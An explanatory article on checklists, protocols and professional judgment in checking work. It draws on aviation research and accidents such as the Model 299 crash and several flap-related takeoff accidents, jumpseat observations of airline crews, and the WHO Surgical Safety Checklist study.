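# Checklists and Standardized Protocols versus Judgment in Professional Checking

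## What checklists, protocols and judgment each do in checking

Professional checking is the examination of work, equipment or decisions for errors before anyone relies on them. Pilots check an aircraft before take-off, food inspectors check kitchens, auditors check accounts, and programmers check one another's code. People in each field must decide how much of the checking to fix in advance. A checklist is a list of items that someone must confirm before the work continues or is approved. A protocol is broader, and prescribes what to examine, in what order and by what criteria. Judgment is the checker's own decision about what to examine, how closely, and how to weigh the findings.

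### The Model 299

Histories of the checklist usually start with a bomber crash at Wright Field, Ohio, on 30 October 1935. Walter Boyne, a former director of the National Air and Space Museum, describes it in *The Checklist* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013). Boeing had entered its Model 299, the four-engined prototype of the B-17, in an Army Air Corps competition. Major Ployer Hill, an experienced test pilot, was flying the type for the first time, with Lieutenant Donald Putt as co-pilot and Boeing's chief test pilot, Leslie Tower, behind them. The bomber rose to about 300 feet with its nose far too high, stalled, fell onto the field and burned. Hill and Tower died of their injuries.

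A board of officers convened by the Air Corps concluded that the crew had taken off with the elevator and rudder locked, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935). These locks keep wind from damaging a parked aircraft's control surfaces. The pin had caught the elevator slightly raised, which a pilot would hardly notice during the takeoff run. After takeoff, the force on the elevator grew with the square of the airspeed and kept pushing the nose up. When the pilot pushed forward to correct this, he moved only the small trim tabs on the elevator's edge, which pushed the nose up further. The board thought it improbable that any pilot would discover the fault in time.

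The usual story is that the crew forgot a step, and Putt remembered it that way. In Samuel's *30 Oct 1935*, a short account for the Air Force's historical foundation, he recalls that neither he nor Hill had unlocked the controls. The board left three explanations open. Nobody may have tried to release the lock, the pilot may have pressed the handle only partway, or he may have pressed it fully and the mechanism failed, although the board had no evidence that it had ever failed before. The difference matters for anyone writing a checklist, because a pilot who had pressed the handle partway could have answered "unlocked" in good faith. To catch the mistake, he would have had to move the controls and watch the surfaces respond. Boyne writes that this customary test apparently did not take place. Putt, however, recalled that they "moved the controls" before opening the throttles. If he was right,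 the crew did carry out a check and still missed the fault.

Air Corps personnel then wrote checklists for take-off, flight, before landing and after landing. Phillip Meilinger, a retired Air Force pilot and historian, explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Fortress Went Down* (2004) that the procedures had become too many and too complicated to memorize. He adds that Air Corps pilots flew the next batch of these bombers for more than 9,200 hours without a major accident. That record is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the checklists contributed, because the new aircraft had different engines, their crews had good reason to remember the locks, and no comparable squadron flew without the lists.

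Boyne and Meilinger both report that Douglas won the competition and that the Air Corps managed to buy only 13 of Boeing's aircraft for testing. Retellings have also changed this outcome. Higgins and Boorman, in *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of Checklists*, a 2016 paper from Boeing, write that the company added checklists, re-entered the competition and won. Boyne traces the idea of the checklist to instructions of 1911 that had the pilot and the mechanic inspect the aircraft independently before every flight, and to a British squadron's written hints of 1918. The habit of keeping the steps on paper in the cockpit spread after 1935, but in 1937 the Royal Air Force still expected its pilots to learn the drill by heart.

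### Four instruments

People use the word "checklist" for several instruments that leave quite different decisions to the checker.

With a **read-and-do list**, someone reads an item, someone performs it, and they move to the next. It suits tasks that are long, rare or dangerous to get wrong. Airline crews and nuclear control-room operators use such lists in emergencies. PRISM's research brief *Cockpit Checklist Fundamentals* (2023) quotes the US Federal Aviation Administration's instruction to its inspectors not to accept an emergency checklist that crews run after completing the steps, unless the operator has substantial evidence that it works. The user still has to recognize which emergency this is, pick the matching list, and notice if the situation stops fitting it.

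A **do-then-confirm list** is for checking work already done. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) describes the normal routine, in which the crew sets up the aircraft from memory, in a sequence pilots call a flow, and then runs a shorter list of the most critical items. One pilot calls out an item and the other verifies it and responds. The list determines which items are checked again, but the pilot still has to judge whether a switch is where it should be, and the FAA warns that crew members may see what they expect to see.

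*Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* (2023), written for specialists whose work includes checking radiation treatment plans, holds that checklists meant to catch errors work best when the person who did the original task is not involved. That separation is rarely complete in a cockpit, because both pilots have been present throughout.

There is little evidence so far that the choice between the styles matters much for ambulance crews. In *A simulation-based randomized trial of ABCDE style cognitive aid* (2023), three-quarters of the teams with a checklist chose, unprompted, to do the work first and verify it afterwards. Their performance did not differ significantly from that of teams who called and answered each item, but only 15% of the teams did this, so the comparison is weak.

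Someone who did not do the work fills in an **inspection form**. The Food and Drug Administration's *Guide 3-B Instructions for Marking the Food Establishment Inspection Report* (2022) is meant to keep US restaurant inspectors from overlooking provisions of the food code and to help them record accurately what they saw. Under the guide, the inspector marks each risk factor item as in compliance, out of compliance, not observed or not applicable. The "not observed" option lets an inspector who never saw the cook handle raw chicken say so, where a plain tick box would force a guess. The inspector still decides where to stand, how long to watch, which fridge to open, and whether a lukewarm dish is a violation or is still cooling.

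Some inspections have no detailed standard to follow. NIST's entry *inspection* reproduces the definition from a 2020 international standard, which covers conformity with detailed requirements or, "on the basis of professional judgement, with general requirements". Accredia, which accredits inspection bodies in Italy, explains in *Inspections* that general requirements are many and variable and that no single reference document covers them, so a technician competent in the field has to evaluate the object as a whole.

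A **scoring rubric** is a written set of criteria for grading or passing a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, grant panels use them to score proposals, and developers now give them to AI reviewers, which are large language models that grade or approve work. A rubric names the qualities that count and often the points for each. It can leave more to judgment than a cockpit checklist does. A pilot can confirm "controls unlocked" by checking a physical fact, but an examiner with four points to award for clarity has to decide what counts as clear in this essay, and whether a good argument in a muddled order earns two points or three.

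### How to tell whether a check works

Two rates describe how well a check works. The catch rate is the share of flawed cases it flags, and the false-fail rate is the share of sound cases it rejects. A checker can always improve one rate and worsen the other by rejecting more or fewer cases, so neither rate means much alone.

Reliability is how often different checkers, or the same checker on different occasions, reach the same verdict on the same case. Validity is how well the verdict reflects the quality or safety that the check is meant to protect. Reliability is easier to measure because it takes only two checkers and a set of cases, whereas measuring validity requires knowing which cases were flawed.

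Suppose an office checks 100 cases, 10 of them flawed. Two checkers pass every case. Their reliability looks perfect because they agree on all 100, and they are right 90% of the time because 90 cases are sound, but they catch none of the flawed ones. Two other checkers each examine every case, flag 8 of the 10 flawed ones and wrongly reject 9 of the 90 sound ones. Each of them is right on 8 + 81 = 89 cases.

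| Kind of checker | Catch rate | False-fail rate | Right verdicts | Agreement between two of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Examines each case | 80% | 10% | 89% | about 81% |

The last figure assumes that the two checkers make their mistakes independently. They then agree on 68% of flawed cases (0.8² + 0.2²) and 82% of sound ones (0.9² + 0.1²), or 80.6 cases across the whole stack. So the checkers who do the job score worse on accuracy and much worse on agreement than the ones who do nothing. Their disagreements are still useful, because if the office sends back any case that either checker flags, it catches 96% of the flawed ones, although it also sends back 19% of the sound ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm missed flaws and false alarms do. Before a take-off, for example, a false alarm causes a delay of a few minutes.

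A completion record is the tick, signature or report stating that someone did the check. Fidelity is how far the person carried it out as intended. Someone can easily complete the record without doing the check as intended. Higgins and Boorman summarize observations of airline crews by the NASA scientist Key Dismukes and others, who found four kinds of lapse: crews skipped the list, missed an item, broke off after an interruption, or answered that something was set when it was not. The false "set" is hard to detect by auditing the records, because it leaves the same record as a proper check. Box-ticking is the general name for recording an item as checked without the examination it calls for.

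### The case for binding the expert and the case against

People who want checkers to be bound by procedure point out that experts forget. Hill was experienced, and Tower knew the Model 299 better than anyone. Skill may even make some lapses more likely. PRISM's brief warns that errors become more likely as an action becomes more predictable, because a crew that does the same thing in the same order every day stops paying attention to it. Experts also differ from one another. Two inspectors with equal training may look in different places and apply different thresholds, and the verdict then depends on which of them does the inspection. The FAA wants operators to apply their procedures uniformly, partly so that each crew member knows what the other is about to do. Those who favor binding procedure also argue that checkers who may skip items at will are most likely to do so when tired or hurried,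 which is when the items are most needed.

The opposing view is that a procedure covers only the cases its writers foresaw. The Model 299 also supports this view. Putt recalled that on earlier aircraft a piece of wood with a red streamer, visible from outside, held the controls. The Model 299's internal lock was new, so a crew could have followed a checklist copied from an older bomber perfectly and found no line for the lock. Higgins and Boorman report that nuclear operators, who face the same limit, follow their emergency lists to the letter while continuing to ask whether the list still suits the state of the plant. This lets them catch errors in the procedures and deal with situations that no procedure covers.

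The second half of this objection is that attention spent on the list is not spent elsewhere. The FAA gives the example of the checklist that crews run while taxiing. Nobody can give full attention to both the list and steering the aircraft, even though doing them together looks like an efficient use of time. Another worry is that overly detailed lists discourage thinking. *Leadership Library*, a set of reading notes, quotes a passage on bad checklists from the surgeon Atul Gawande's book *The Checklist Manifesto*. In it, Boorman of Boeing, who designs checklists for a living and so is unlikely to resent them, complains that lists which spell out every single step "turn people's brains off rather than turn them on".

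Few people argue for relying only on checklists and protocols or only on judgment. They mostly disagree about how many serious errors come from forgetting a known step, how many come from failing to recognize something new, and how much checkers overlook because they are working down a list. The answers vary by trade. Where nearly all serious errors are known ones, requiring experts to follow a protocol does little harm. It can do more harm at a plant with a novel process, where a safety inspector may face problems the protocol doesn't cover.

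### Four effects a procedure may have

A procedure can help in several separate ways, and a given checklist may help in only one of them, so "Do checklists work?" is too broad a question.

The most obvious function of a checklist is to remind people of steps they know but would otherwise miss. The Air Corps used checklists for this purpose in 1935, and cockpit designers have since worked out detailed rules for doing so.

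Checklists also support team communication. *Checklist Manifesto*, a reader's notes on Gawande's book, distinguishes checks that keep people from overlooking "the stupid but critical stuff" from checks that make them talk, coordinate and accept responsibility. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has both kinds. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* (2023), the plan for a hospital study, lists a shared understanding of the task and the confidence to voice concerns among the believed benefits of checklists.

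*Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements* (Beaugé, Kusch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomized 29 German hospital trauma teams to a day of simulated emergencies with or without checklists. The trial measured how far team members agreed on who does what and who tells whom. Agreement rose from 71% to 78% with checklists and from 72% to 77% without them, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. There was weak evidence of an advantage for checklists on who does what, which a larger trial might confirm or overturn. Most of the gain came with the training, but in a before-and-after study of the checklist teams alone, it would have looked like an effect of the checklists.

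A procedure may also help checkers who work separately reach the same verdicts. An organization with hundreds of inspectors or examiners wants this from an inspection form or a rubric because it owes the same treatment to everyone they judge. More agreement is an improvement only if the catch rate does not fall, since the two checkers who passed all 100 cases agreed completely.

Finally, a procedure directs attention. An inspector whose form has a line for fridge temperature will look at the thermometer, even in a kitchen that seems spotless. This effect has the most obvious drawback of the four, since the form gives the inspector no reason to look behind the fridge.

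## Catching forgotten steps: checklists in the cockpit

When experienced pilots have memory failures, they nearly always forget to do something rather than how to do it. For *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes read 1,299 reports from 2001, a random fifth of that year's airline reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary US scheme. They found 75 memory failures by pilots. In one, a crew recalled another aircraft's clearance as their own. In the other 74, pilots had meant to do something and failed to do it when the moment came. Voluntary reports can't show how common such lapses are, and many gave too little detail to classify. Still, the imbalance makes sense, because a pilot can look up a forgotten radio frequency but has no reason to look anything up after forgetting to change frequency.

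### Why skilled people leave out familiar steps

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for remembering to act at the right moment. It depends on cues, because people don't search for an intention they have forgotten. After hundreds of repetitions of a routine, each step cues the next, which saves effort and makes forgetting rare as long as the steps follow their usual order.

A missing cue was the main factor in 27 of the 74 cases. In 13 reports a crew landed without clearance, nearly always because they had not switched their radio to the control tower. The approach controller normally tells a crew to switch at once. In Nowinski and colleagues' examples, the controller told them to switch a little later, at a set point on the approach. They were busy when they reached it, and nobody reminded them. Most crews noticed soon after landing, when they went to switch to the ground controller's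 frequency and found the radio still tuned to approach.

Habit accounted for another 14 cases. One crew accepted a change of route and then flew straight on along an airway they used three or four times a week. In 19 cases, pilots stopped watching for the moment to act. One crew climbed through their assigned altitude while the first officer hunted for a switch. In the last 14, pilots had probably never fixed in their minds what they would need to do. For instance, a crew sent to a different runway while taxiing took off with the heading selector still set for the old one. Nowinski and colleagues inferred these causes from short narratives, and many cases fitted more than one cause, so the counts are rough.

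Interruptions cause missed steps by breaking the sequence in which each step prompts the next. Degani and Wiener (1991), who observed airline crews and interviewed pilots for NASA, collected several examples. One crew stopped partway through the engine start checklist to wait for fuel, with a visitor in the cockpit and a ramp agent talking to them. When they resumed, they missed the only line about fuel. The pilot glanced at the gauges while taxiing, thought they looked "about right", and discovered the shortage at cruising altitude. A paper list doesn't show where its user stopped, so the pilot has to hold the place in short-term memory, and a single radio call can make the pilot forget it.

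A pilot who has missed a step may also remember doing it. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, point out that someone who has set the same switch on countless flights can mistake a memory of an earlier flight for a memory of this one. The earlier flight may have been only a few hours ago. Beginners have fewer such memories to confuse, so this mistake becomes easier to make with experience, even though practice removes some other errors.

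### From set-up to completion call

Running a checklist is also a familiar routine, and each part of it can fail for the same reasons. The normal do-then-confirm routine is valuable because the pilot does the work and then checks it. A pilot who skips the set-up from memory and works straight from the list has one chance instead of two to catch each listed item, and no chance to catch the unlisted ones. At one airline, the set-up for descent included switching on the seat belt sign, checking the cabin pressurization and scanning the flight instruments for failure warnings. The checklist repeated only the first two, so a pilot who went straight to it would never scan the instruments.

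Someone then has to remember to call for the list, which itself relies on prospective memory. Pilots tend to use an event as the cue, such as the closing of the doors, the clearance to taxi or the descent through 18,000 feet. If they are busy when the event passes, they may not think of the list again.

The pilot calling out the checklist is supposed to read each item, or challenge, from the card or screen. Degani and Wiener saw pilots at night take the card from its slot without turning on a light to read it. Others touched the card where it lay, then recited the items from memory.

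The pilot who answers must now look at the switch or gauge, or the item has not been checked. This is hard to do well hundreds of times, because the item is almost always right. Pilots told Degani and Wiener that they had seen a control in the wrong position, perceived it as correct and answered accordingly. A pilot might look at a flap handle at zero and call out "five", because it had been at five at that point in every other flight. Nearly everyone they interviewed agreed that checklists often became a "sing-song", with replies given from memory. Dismukes and Berman add that a glance of less than about 300 milliseconds is too short to take in the information.

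The pilot who answers a checklist item should tell the other pilot what he or she saw. Before landing, one pilot reads "landing gear" and the other answers "down, three green", referring to the three lights that show each leg is locked in place. The pilot reading the list should then look too. Degani and Wiener watched some pilots read the list without ever looking up from it, which left only one person to verify the items.

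Finally, the reader announces that the checklist is complete. With a paper list, this announcement is the only reliable signal that no items remain. In Chicago, a crew pressed for time let a mechanic push their aircraft back from the gate before they had finished the engine-start checklist. They realized their mistake when the mechanic, who was lucky to escape injury, had trouble disconnecting the tow bar and asked whether one of the hydraulic systems was under pressure.

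### Degani and Wiener's design rules

NASA began studying checklists after recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, according to AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023), a trade press article. NASA's researchers found faults in the physical design of checklists and social reasons why pilots misused or ignored them. Degani and Wiener write in *Cockpit Checklists*, the journal version of their study, that the checklist had until then "escaped the scrutiny of the human factors profession".

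Much of the advice concerns wording. A response should give the actual state or value, such as "altimeters 30.10", so that the pilot has to read it. Many lists instead used "set" or "checked", which a tired pilot can say without reading anything and which tells a listening colleague nothing that could expose a mistake. One crew answered "checked and set" for their airspeed markers and noticed only during the takeoff roll that the markers still showed the previous landing speeds.

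Degani and Wiener recommend that the list follow the same path across the panels as the set-up, preferably from top to bottom, so that the pilot's hand and eyes help to keep the place if someone interrupts. The most critical items belong near the start. A captain usually calls for a list at a quiet moment, when the first item has the best chance of proper attention, and interruptions become more likely as the list goes on. Many designers had put the flaps near the end, so that crews would check them close to takeoff. They thought this was a mistake, because a crew has the least time to find and correct anything just before takeoff.

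Checklists can also be too long. Some older aircraft had 76 items to check before the first engine start of the day. Designers should group the items by system and leave visible gaps between the groups, since people keep a few groups in mind more easily than a long list. They can repeat one or two vital items, particularly flaps, because a change of runway or weather can make an earlier setting wrong. Repeating many items would make pilots pay less attention to all of them.

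The list should also fit what is happening around the aircraft. A pilot at Denver reported that his airline's preflight list had a line for fuel, although the fuel was not yet on board in about three-quarters of departures when crews ran the list. His crew postponed the item, took off, discovered about ten minutes into the flight that nobody had fueled the aircraft, and turned back. For the same reason, Degani and Wiener want crews to finish the taxi list close to the gate and well away from active runways, where both pilots should be looking outside.

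Rules for designing checklists can conflict. On the "systems engineering" view that Flight Safety Foundation (1991) describes, a list meant to verify the aircraft's configuration should contain every item, whereas designers who start from human limits want a short list. The same conflict arises in wording. Dismukes and Berman found an item, "Pressurization", whose response, "Checked", covered four switches and two kinds of indicator. Splitting the item would make clear what the pilot must look at, but would also lengthen the list and give pilots more lines to miss.

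Degani and Wiener derived their rules from observation, interviews, incident reports and existing psychology, and did not compare crews using old and new checklists. Many airlines revised their checklists in response. Two decades later, Dismukes and Berman had the impression that checklist design had improved considerably, but wrote that few studies had tested the assumptions behind it. The rules are sensible, and some follow closely from how memory works, but nobody knows how many errors each one prevents.

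### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose a crew omits a step once in 1,000 flights, and the checklist fails to catch one omission in 100. If the two failures are independent, both happen on one flight in 100,000 (0.001 × 0.01).

Now suppose that an interruption caused the omission, and that 30% of the time the same interruption also spoils the check. The crew may be late or have lost its place, or the pilot may answer from a false memory of taking the step. When the check isn't spoiled, it still misses one omission in 100. Overall, the check misses 30.7% of omissions (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.01), so the error survives once in about 3,300 flights, roughly 30 times as often as in the independent case.

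These figures are invented, but they show where effort would pay.

| Change to the dependent case | An omission survives about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 3,300 flights |
| The unspoiled check misses 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100 | 3,300 flights |
| The crew omits the step half as often | 6,500 flights |
| The interruption spoils the check 15% of the time instead of 30% | 6,300 flights |
| A separate warning, with unrelated faults, fails 1 time in 100 | 330,000 flights |

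Making pilots ten times more careful on a calm day achieves almost nothing, because the errors that get through happen on bad days. Adding a check that isn't affected by whatever is impairing the crew helps far more.

There is direct evidence that real checks fail together. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes an airline with a mixed fleet of Boeing 737s. On a few of these aircraft, the first officer had to set the pressurization system to flight mode. On one flight the first officer did not do this, perhaps out of habit from the more common aircraft. The crew then missed the error on two successive checklists, although both covered that panel. If crews missed one error in 100 on each checklist, and the misses were independent, they would miss only one in 10,000 on both. Berman and Dismukes found this case in a sample of 60 flights.

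### Sixty flights from the jumpseat

The sample came from Dismukes and Berman's study of how well checklists and monitoring work on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crews of three airlines, though one airline accounted for only two of the flights. He recorded every deviation from the airlines' written procedures, however small, and noted whether anyone caught it and what resulted. He counted 899 deviations: 391 in monitoring, 314 in the primary work of operating the aircraft, and 194 in the use of checklists. Each flight had between one and 38 deviations.

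The checklist deviations fell into six types.

| Deviation in checklist use | Seen | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Used the list to do the set-up, instead of to confirm it | 48 | 1 |
| Answered without looking, or without taking in what was there | 43 | 7 |
| Omitted an item, or did it wrongly or only in part | 42 | 6 |
| Started the list at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Ran the list from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Did not call for the list | 13 | 10 |
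| All | 194 | 28 |

Several kinds of lapse can lead a pilot to answer a checklist item wrongly. One captain was looking down at his flight bag when the first officer asked about the doors. He answered "closed" while an indicator overhead showed the rear cargo door open, and the first officer caught the error. Another captain answered "on" for an air supply that was off, but he was looking at the switch, so an instruction to look would not have helped him.

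The table also shows that crews are better at noticing a forgotten checklist than one done improperly. When one pilot forgot to call for the list, the other usually suggested it, but no one objected in any of the 17 cases where a pilot ran the list from memory. A list run from memory sounds much like one read from the card, and the aircraft is usually set correctly anyway.

Somebody caught or at least discussed only 18% of the 899 deviations. Dismukes and Berman found this disquieting, and noted that earlier observers had reported 36% on normal flights and 63% in a simulator. Their figure is lower partly because Berman recorded trivial deviations, which a sensible colleague may let pass. The most frequent was a late or missing "1,000 feet to go" call before the aircraft levelled off, when an automatic chime was about to give the same alert. Crews and others caught 32 of 62 wrongly set aircraft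 systems, which is closer to a measure of a checklist's catch rate than the overall 18%. Some of those 62 items were on no checklist, and someone just happened to spot some of the errors, but catching about half is still far below the 99% in the first calculation above.

Captains and first officers made about the same number of deviations, but captains caught more when monitoring. They caught 27.9% of the deviations made while the first officer was flying, whereas first officers caught 12.1% when the roles were reversed. Berman could not tell from the jumpseat whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet about more of them. Earlier simulator studies suggest that silence was at least part of the reason, because first officers tended to hint where captains gave orders, and spoke up less when the error would embarrass the captain. Both ranks most often explained their silence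 by saying that the error had seemed too minor to mention.

Dismukes and Berman warn against taking the raw total of 899 as a sign that these crews were careless. At one airline, a single flight involved ten checklists with 197 challenges and responses. The average flight had 3.2 checklist deviations, which on that airline's lists would be about 1.6 for every 100 challenges and responses. Because each item can go wrong in several ways, Dismukes and Berman put the rate per opportunity at probably well under 1%, which is normal for skilled work. A crew can do nearly everything right and still deviate several times on each flight, because a flight contains so many opportunities for error.

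On the 31 flights that Dismukes and Berman analyzed for consequences, 460 of 518 deviations had no effect beyond weakening a safeguard, while 44 put the aircraft into a state that the crew then had to correct, such as a wrong speed or a wrongly set system. This is reassuring about airline safety, but it encourages bad habits. Unlike a pilot who botches a landing and feels the bounce immediately, a pilot who answers a checklist item without looking almost always sees no consequence, and gradually learns that looking is unnecessary.

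The study had only one observer per flight, so nobody could measure whether a second observer would have recorded the same things. Berman used the direction of a pilot's head to judge whether the pilot had looked at an item, and he missed events while he was writing. The crews knew he was there, so they may be less careful when unobserved. Crews with more checklist deviations before takeoff also tended to have more afterwards (a correlation of 0.54), which suggests that some habits were particular to certain crews.

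### Four takeoffs

Three airliners crashed after their crews tried to take off without extending the flaps, the surfaces at the back of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. All three crews had checklists with a line for the flaps.

The crew of Northwest Airlines flight 255 did not run the taxi checklist at Detroit in August 1987, so they did not catch that the flaps were not set. The captain was supposed to call for the checklist but didn't, and the first officer did not ask whether he was ready for it. Other Northwest pilots told the NTSB that they usually ran this list within a minute or two of starting to taxi. That night, the crew spent those minutes on new weather information and runway data. According to Degani and Wiener's account of the findings, by the time the crew was free, the aircraft had passed the surroundings that normally reminded pilots to run the list. The first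 officer may also have postponed setting the flaps until he knew which runway they would use. The NTSB named the failure to use the taxi checklist as the cause.

The crew of Delta Air Lines flight 1141 ran the checklist at Dallas–Fort Worth in 1988. The second officer called "flaps", and the first officer gave the correct reply, "fifteen, fifteen, green light". The cockpit recording shows less than a second between the call and the reply, which left hardly any time to look at the handle, the gauge and the light. The flaps were up, though a record of the checklist would have shown every item completed. The flaps item came late on that airline's list, after the start of the last engine, and the tower had just cleared the crew to the runway sooner than they expected.

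Spanair flight 5022 crashed at Madrid in August 2008 on its second attempt to depart, after the crew had returned to the stand with a faulty temperature probe. Spain's accident investigators found that the captain had cut the after-start checklist short just before the flaps item by asking the first officer to request permission to taxi. In the last checklist before takeoff, the first officer recited the correct flap values, although the flaps were not set to them. The interruption had removed the first check, and the second failed because the first officer expected the flaps to be set.

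All three aircraft also had a warning horn that should have sounded when the pilots advanced the throttles, but on all three it stayed silent. Such horns can still prevent accidents. Dismukes and Berman mention numerous incident reports in which the horn worked and the crew stopped on the runway. Crashes include only the cases where every defence failed, so studying them can show how checks fail but not how often.

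On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream IV business jet crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board. The two pilots had tried to take off with the gust lock on, the same kind of device that had held the controls of the Model 299. The NTSB found from the aircraft's recorded data that the pilots had not done a complete control check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. That check, which moves the controls through their full range, would have exposed the lock.

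Forgetting is a poor explanation for skipping the check 98% of the time. The crew had flown together for years and had apparently stopped doing it. The controls had been free on each earlier flight, so the omission had no consequences they could notice. A better-designed checklist would not have helped pilots who weren't using one. The NTSB also faulted the aircraft's design because the gust lock failed to keep the throttles from moving far enough for a takeoff.

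### Remedies and the evidence for them

The easiest remedy is to point. Berman watched a first officer point to each item on the overhead panel as he called it out, which drew both pilots' eyes to the switch and slowed them down a little. For altitude changes, some airlines require one pilot to point to the new figure in the altitude selector and the other, who may also point, to say it aloud. Degani and Wiener recommend touching controls for much the same reason, because it keeps the pilot's eyes on the control.

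Slowing down should help too, since quick checks are less accurate and an extra half-second per item causes very little delay. But it is unnatural, because practice makes any action faster and more automatic, so a pilot who rushes through a list may feel proficient. Dismukes and Berman argue that airlines give conflicting instructions when they tell crews to be deliberate while also pressing them to leave on time.

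The psychology behind pointing and slowing down is sound, but neither Dismukes and Berman nor Degani and Wiener tested these remedies in the cockpit. Dismukes and Berman say that their explanations are conjectures and call for experiments on the proposed remedies. Pointing can become automatic, and it would help least with a captain who looks directly at a switch and sees what he expects.

The evidence on omitted items is somewhat better. Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear plants that users miss about one item in 100 when they can't mark items off, and about three in 1,000 when they can. Pilots have improvised ways to track completed items, such as moving a thumb down the card or using a grease pencil. One airline installed a panel on which the pilot flips a switch beside each completed item to turn off its light, so unfinished items stay lit.

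Simple electronic checklists keep track of the pilots' place in the list but leave them to check each item. Others connect to sensors. One manufacturer's version shows completed items in green and outstanding ones in white, so the crew can go directly to what is left. Dismukes and Berman expected the next generation to carry postponed items into a later list and to sound an alert if the crew began the next phase of flight with a list unfinished. These functions help with interruptions because a late clearance or a talkative visitor does not affect a sensor on the flaps. However, only one of the 60 observed flights had an electronic checklist, so the study provides no basis for comparing them with other kinds.

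One concern about electronic checklists is that pilots will stop checking the instruments themselves. Everett Palmer, Asaf Degani and Kathleen Mosier studied this at NASA in the early 1990s with twelve airline crews in a simulator. Some crews used a paper list, some used an electronic list and acknowledged every item, and some used an electronic list that marked items complete automatically. In one scenario, a fire warning indicated a problem with one engine while other instruments showed that the other engine was in worse condition. Three-quarters of the crews with the automatic list shut down the healthier engine, compared with a quarter of those with paper. With only twelve crews split among three lists, the difference was about two crews. The result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how large the effect would be in service.

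Over-reliance on an electronic checklist matters more for items that no sensor checks. Suppose the electronic list doubles how often pilots omit a step, from once in 1,000 flights to once in 500. If a sensor checks that step and fails once in 1,000 times, the omission goes undetected once in 500,000 flights, far less often than with the paper list. Without a sensor, the crew omits the step twice as often as before and has no added protection. The sensors that Dismukes and Berman describe covered only some of the items, so the danger is that pilots learn to trust the green lines and then treat the rest of the list the same way.

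The arithmetic above shows why a separate warning is valuable, provided it works and the crew understands it. Before Helios Airways flight 522 in August 2005, maintenance staff had apparently left the Boeing 737's pressurization in manual mode. The pilots missed this in their set-up and again on two checklists. As the cabin lost pressure during the climb, the warning horn sounded. The pilots mistook it for the takeoff configuration warning, which made the same noise and which they had heard in tests before every flight. They were still working on the wrong problem when they lost consciousness, and all 121 people on board died.

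Warnings also can't cover everything one pilot might notice about another's work. Some captains already start a trip by telling the first officer that they expect to make errors and that "it is your job to catch them and point them out". Dismukes and Berman recommend this practice because first officers caught so few of their captains' deviations.

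## Pausing a team to check together: hospital checklists and patient outcomes

Some first officers see a captain's error and keep quiet, and the same problem occurs in surgical teams, which are larger. A surgeon, an anaesthetist and several nurses may meet for the first time in the operating room, and each may know something the others need. The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, launched in 2008, makes the team stop three times and go through a list aloud, partly as a reminder and partly to get people talking. Because complications after surgery are common, unlike airline crashes, researchers have been able to measure whether patients do better when teams use a checklist.

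### Nineteen items at three pauses

The team stops before the anaesthetist puts the patient to sleep (the sign in), before the surgeon makes the first cut (the time out), and before the patient leaves the operating theatre (the sign out).

| Pause | Steps and facts to confirm | Things to talk about |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Patient confirms identity, site, operation and consent; site marked; anaesthesia checks done; oxygen monitor working; allergies; difficult airway; risk of heavy bleeding | None |
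| Time out | Patient, site and operation confirmed aloud; antibiotic given within the last hour; scans on display | Names and roles of everyone present; difficulties the surgeon expects; the anaesthetist's concerns; the nurses' concerns |
| Sign out | Name of the operation recorded; instruments, sponges and needles counted; specimens labelled | Equipment problems; concerns for the patient's recovery |

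The left-hand items work like a cockpit checklist. Everyone in the room knows that an antibiotic before the incision lowers the risk of infection, but each person may assume that somebody else has given it. Nurses count the sponges so that none is left inside the patient. Someone can check whether each of these steps was done.

The six items on the right do not check a fact of this kind. A nurse saying her name and role changes nothing about the patient, but the hope is that someone who has already spoken once will find it easier to speak again on noticing a problem. When a surgeon says that a tumour lies close to a large vein, the anaesthetist can have blood ready. Some items both check a fact and help the team communicate. A question about heavy bleeding has a yes-or-no answer, but it may also be how the anaesthetist learns what the surgeon expects.

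de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety*, a review of 25 studies, describe these as a direct and an indirect route to better outcomes. Timely antibiotics should reduce infections and little else. Better teamwork should reduce complications of every kind, including ones that no item mentions. That would make it much the more valuable effect, but a team can also tick "introductions" after mumbling their names at the floor.

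### Eight hospitals, before and after

The checklist became famous through one study, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), which compared patients before and after eight hospitals introduced it. The hospitals were in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara in Tanzania, and the study ran from October 2007 to September 2008. A local team at each hospital introduced the checklist with lectures, written materials and direct guidance. The share of patients with a complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

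Deaths fell by nearly half, which is a very large effect for a paper checklist, but the absolute difference was probably fewer than 30 deaths. That estimate assumes that about half of the study's 7,688 patients were treated before the checklist was introduced and half after.

Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) reported that the United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up nationwide checklist programmes by the time the results appeared. Gawande, the study's senior author, said there should be "no time wasted" in introducing the checklist elsewhere. Haynes said it had "a visible impact in every site".

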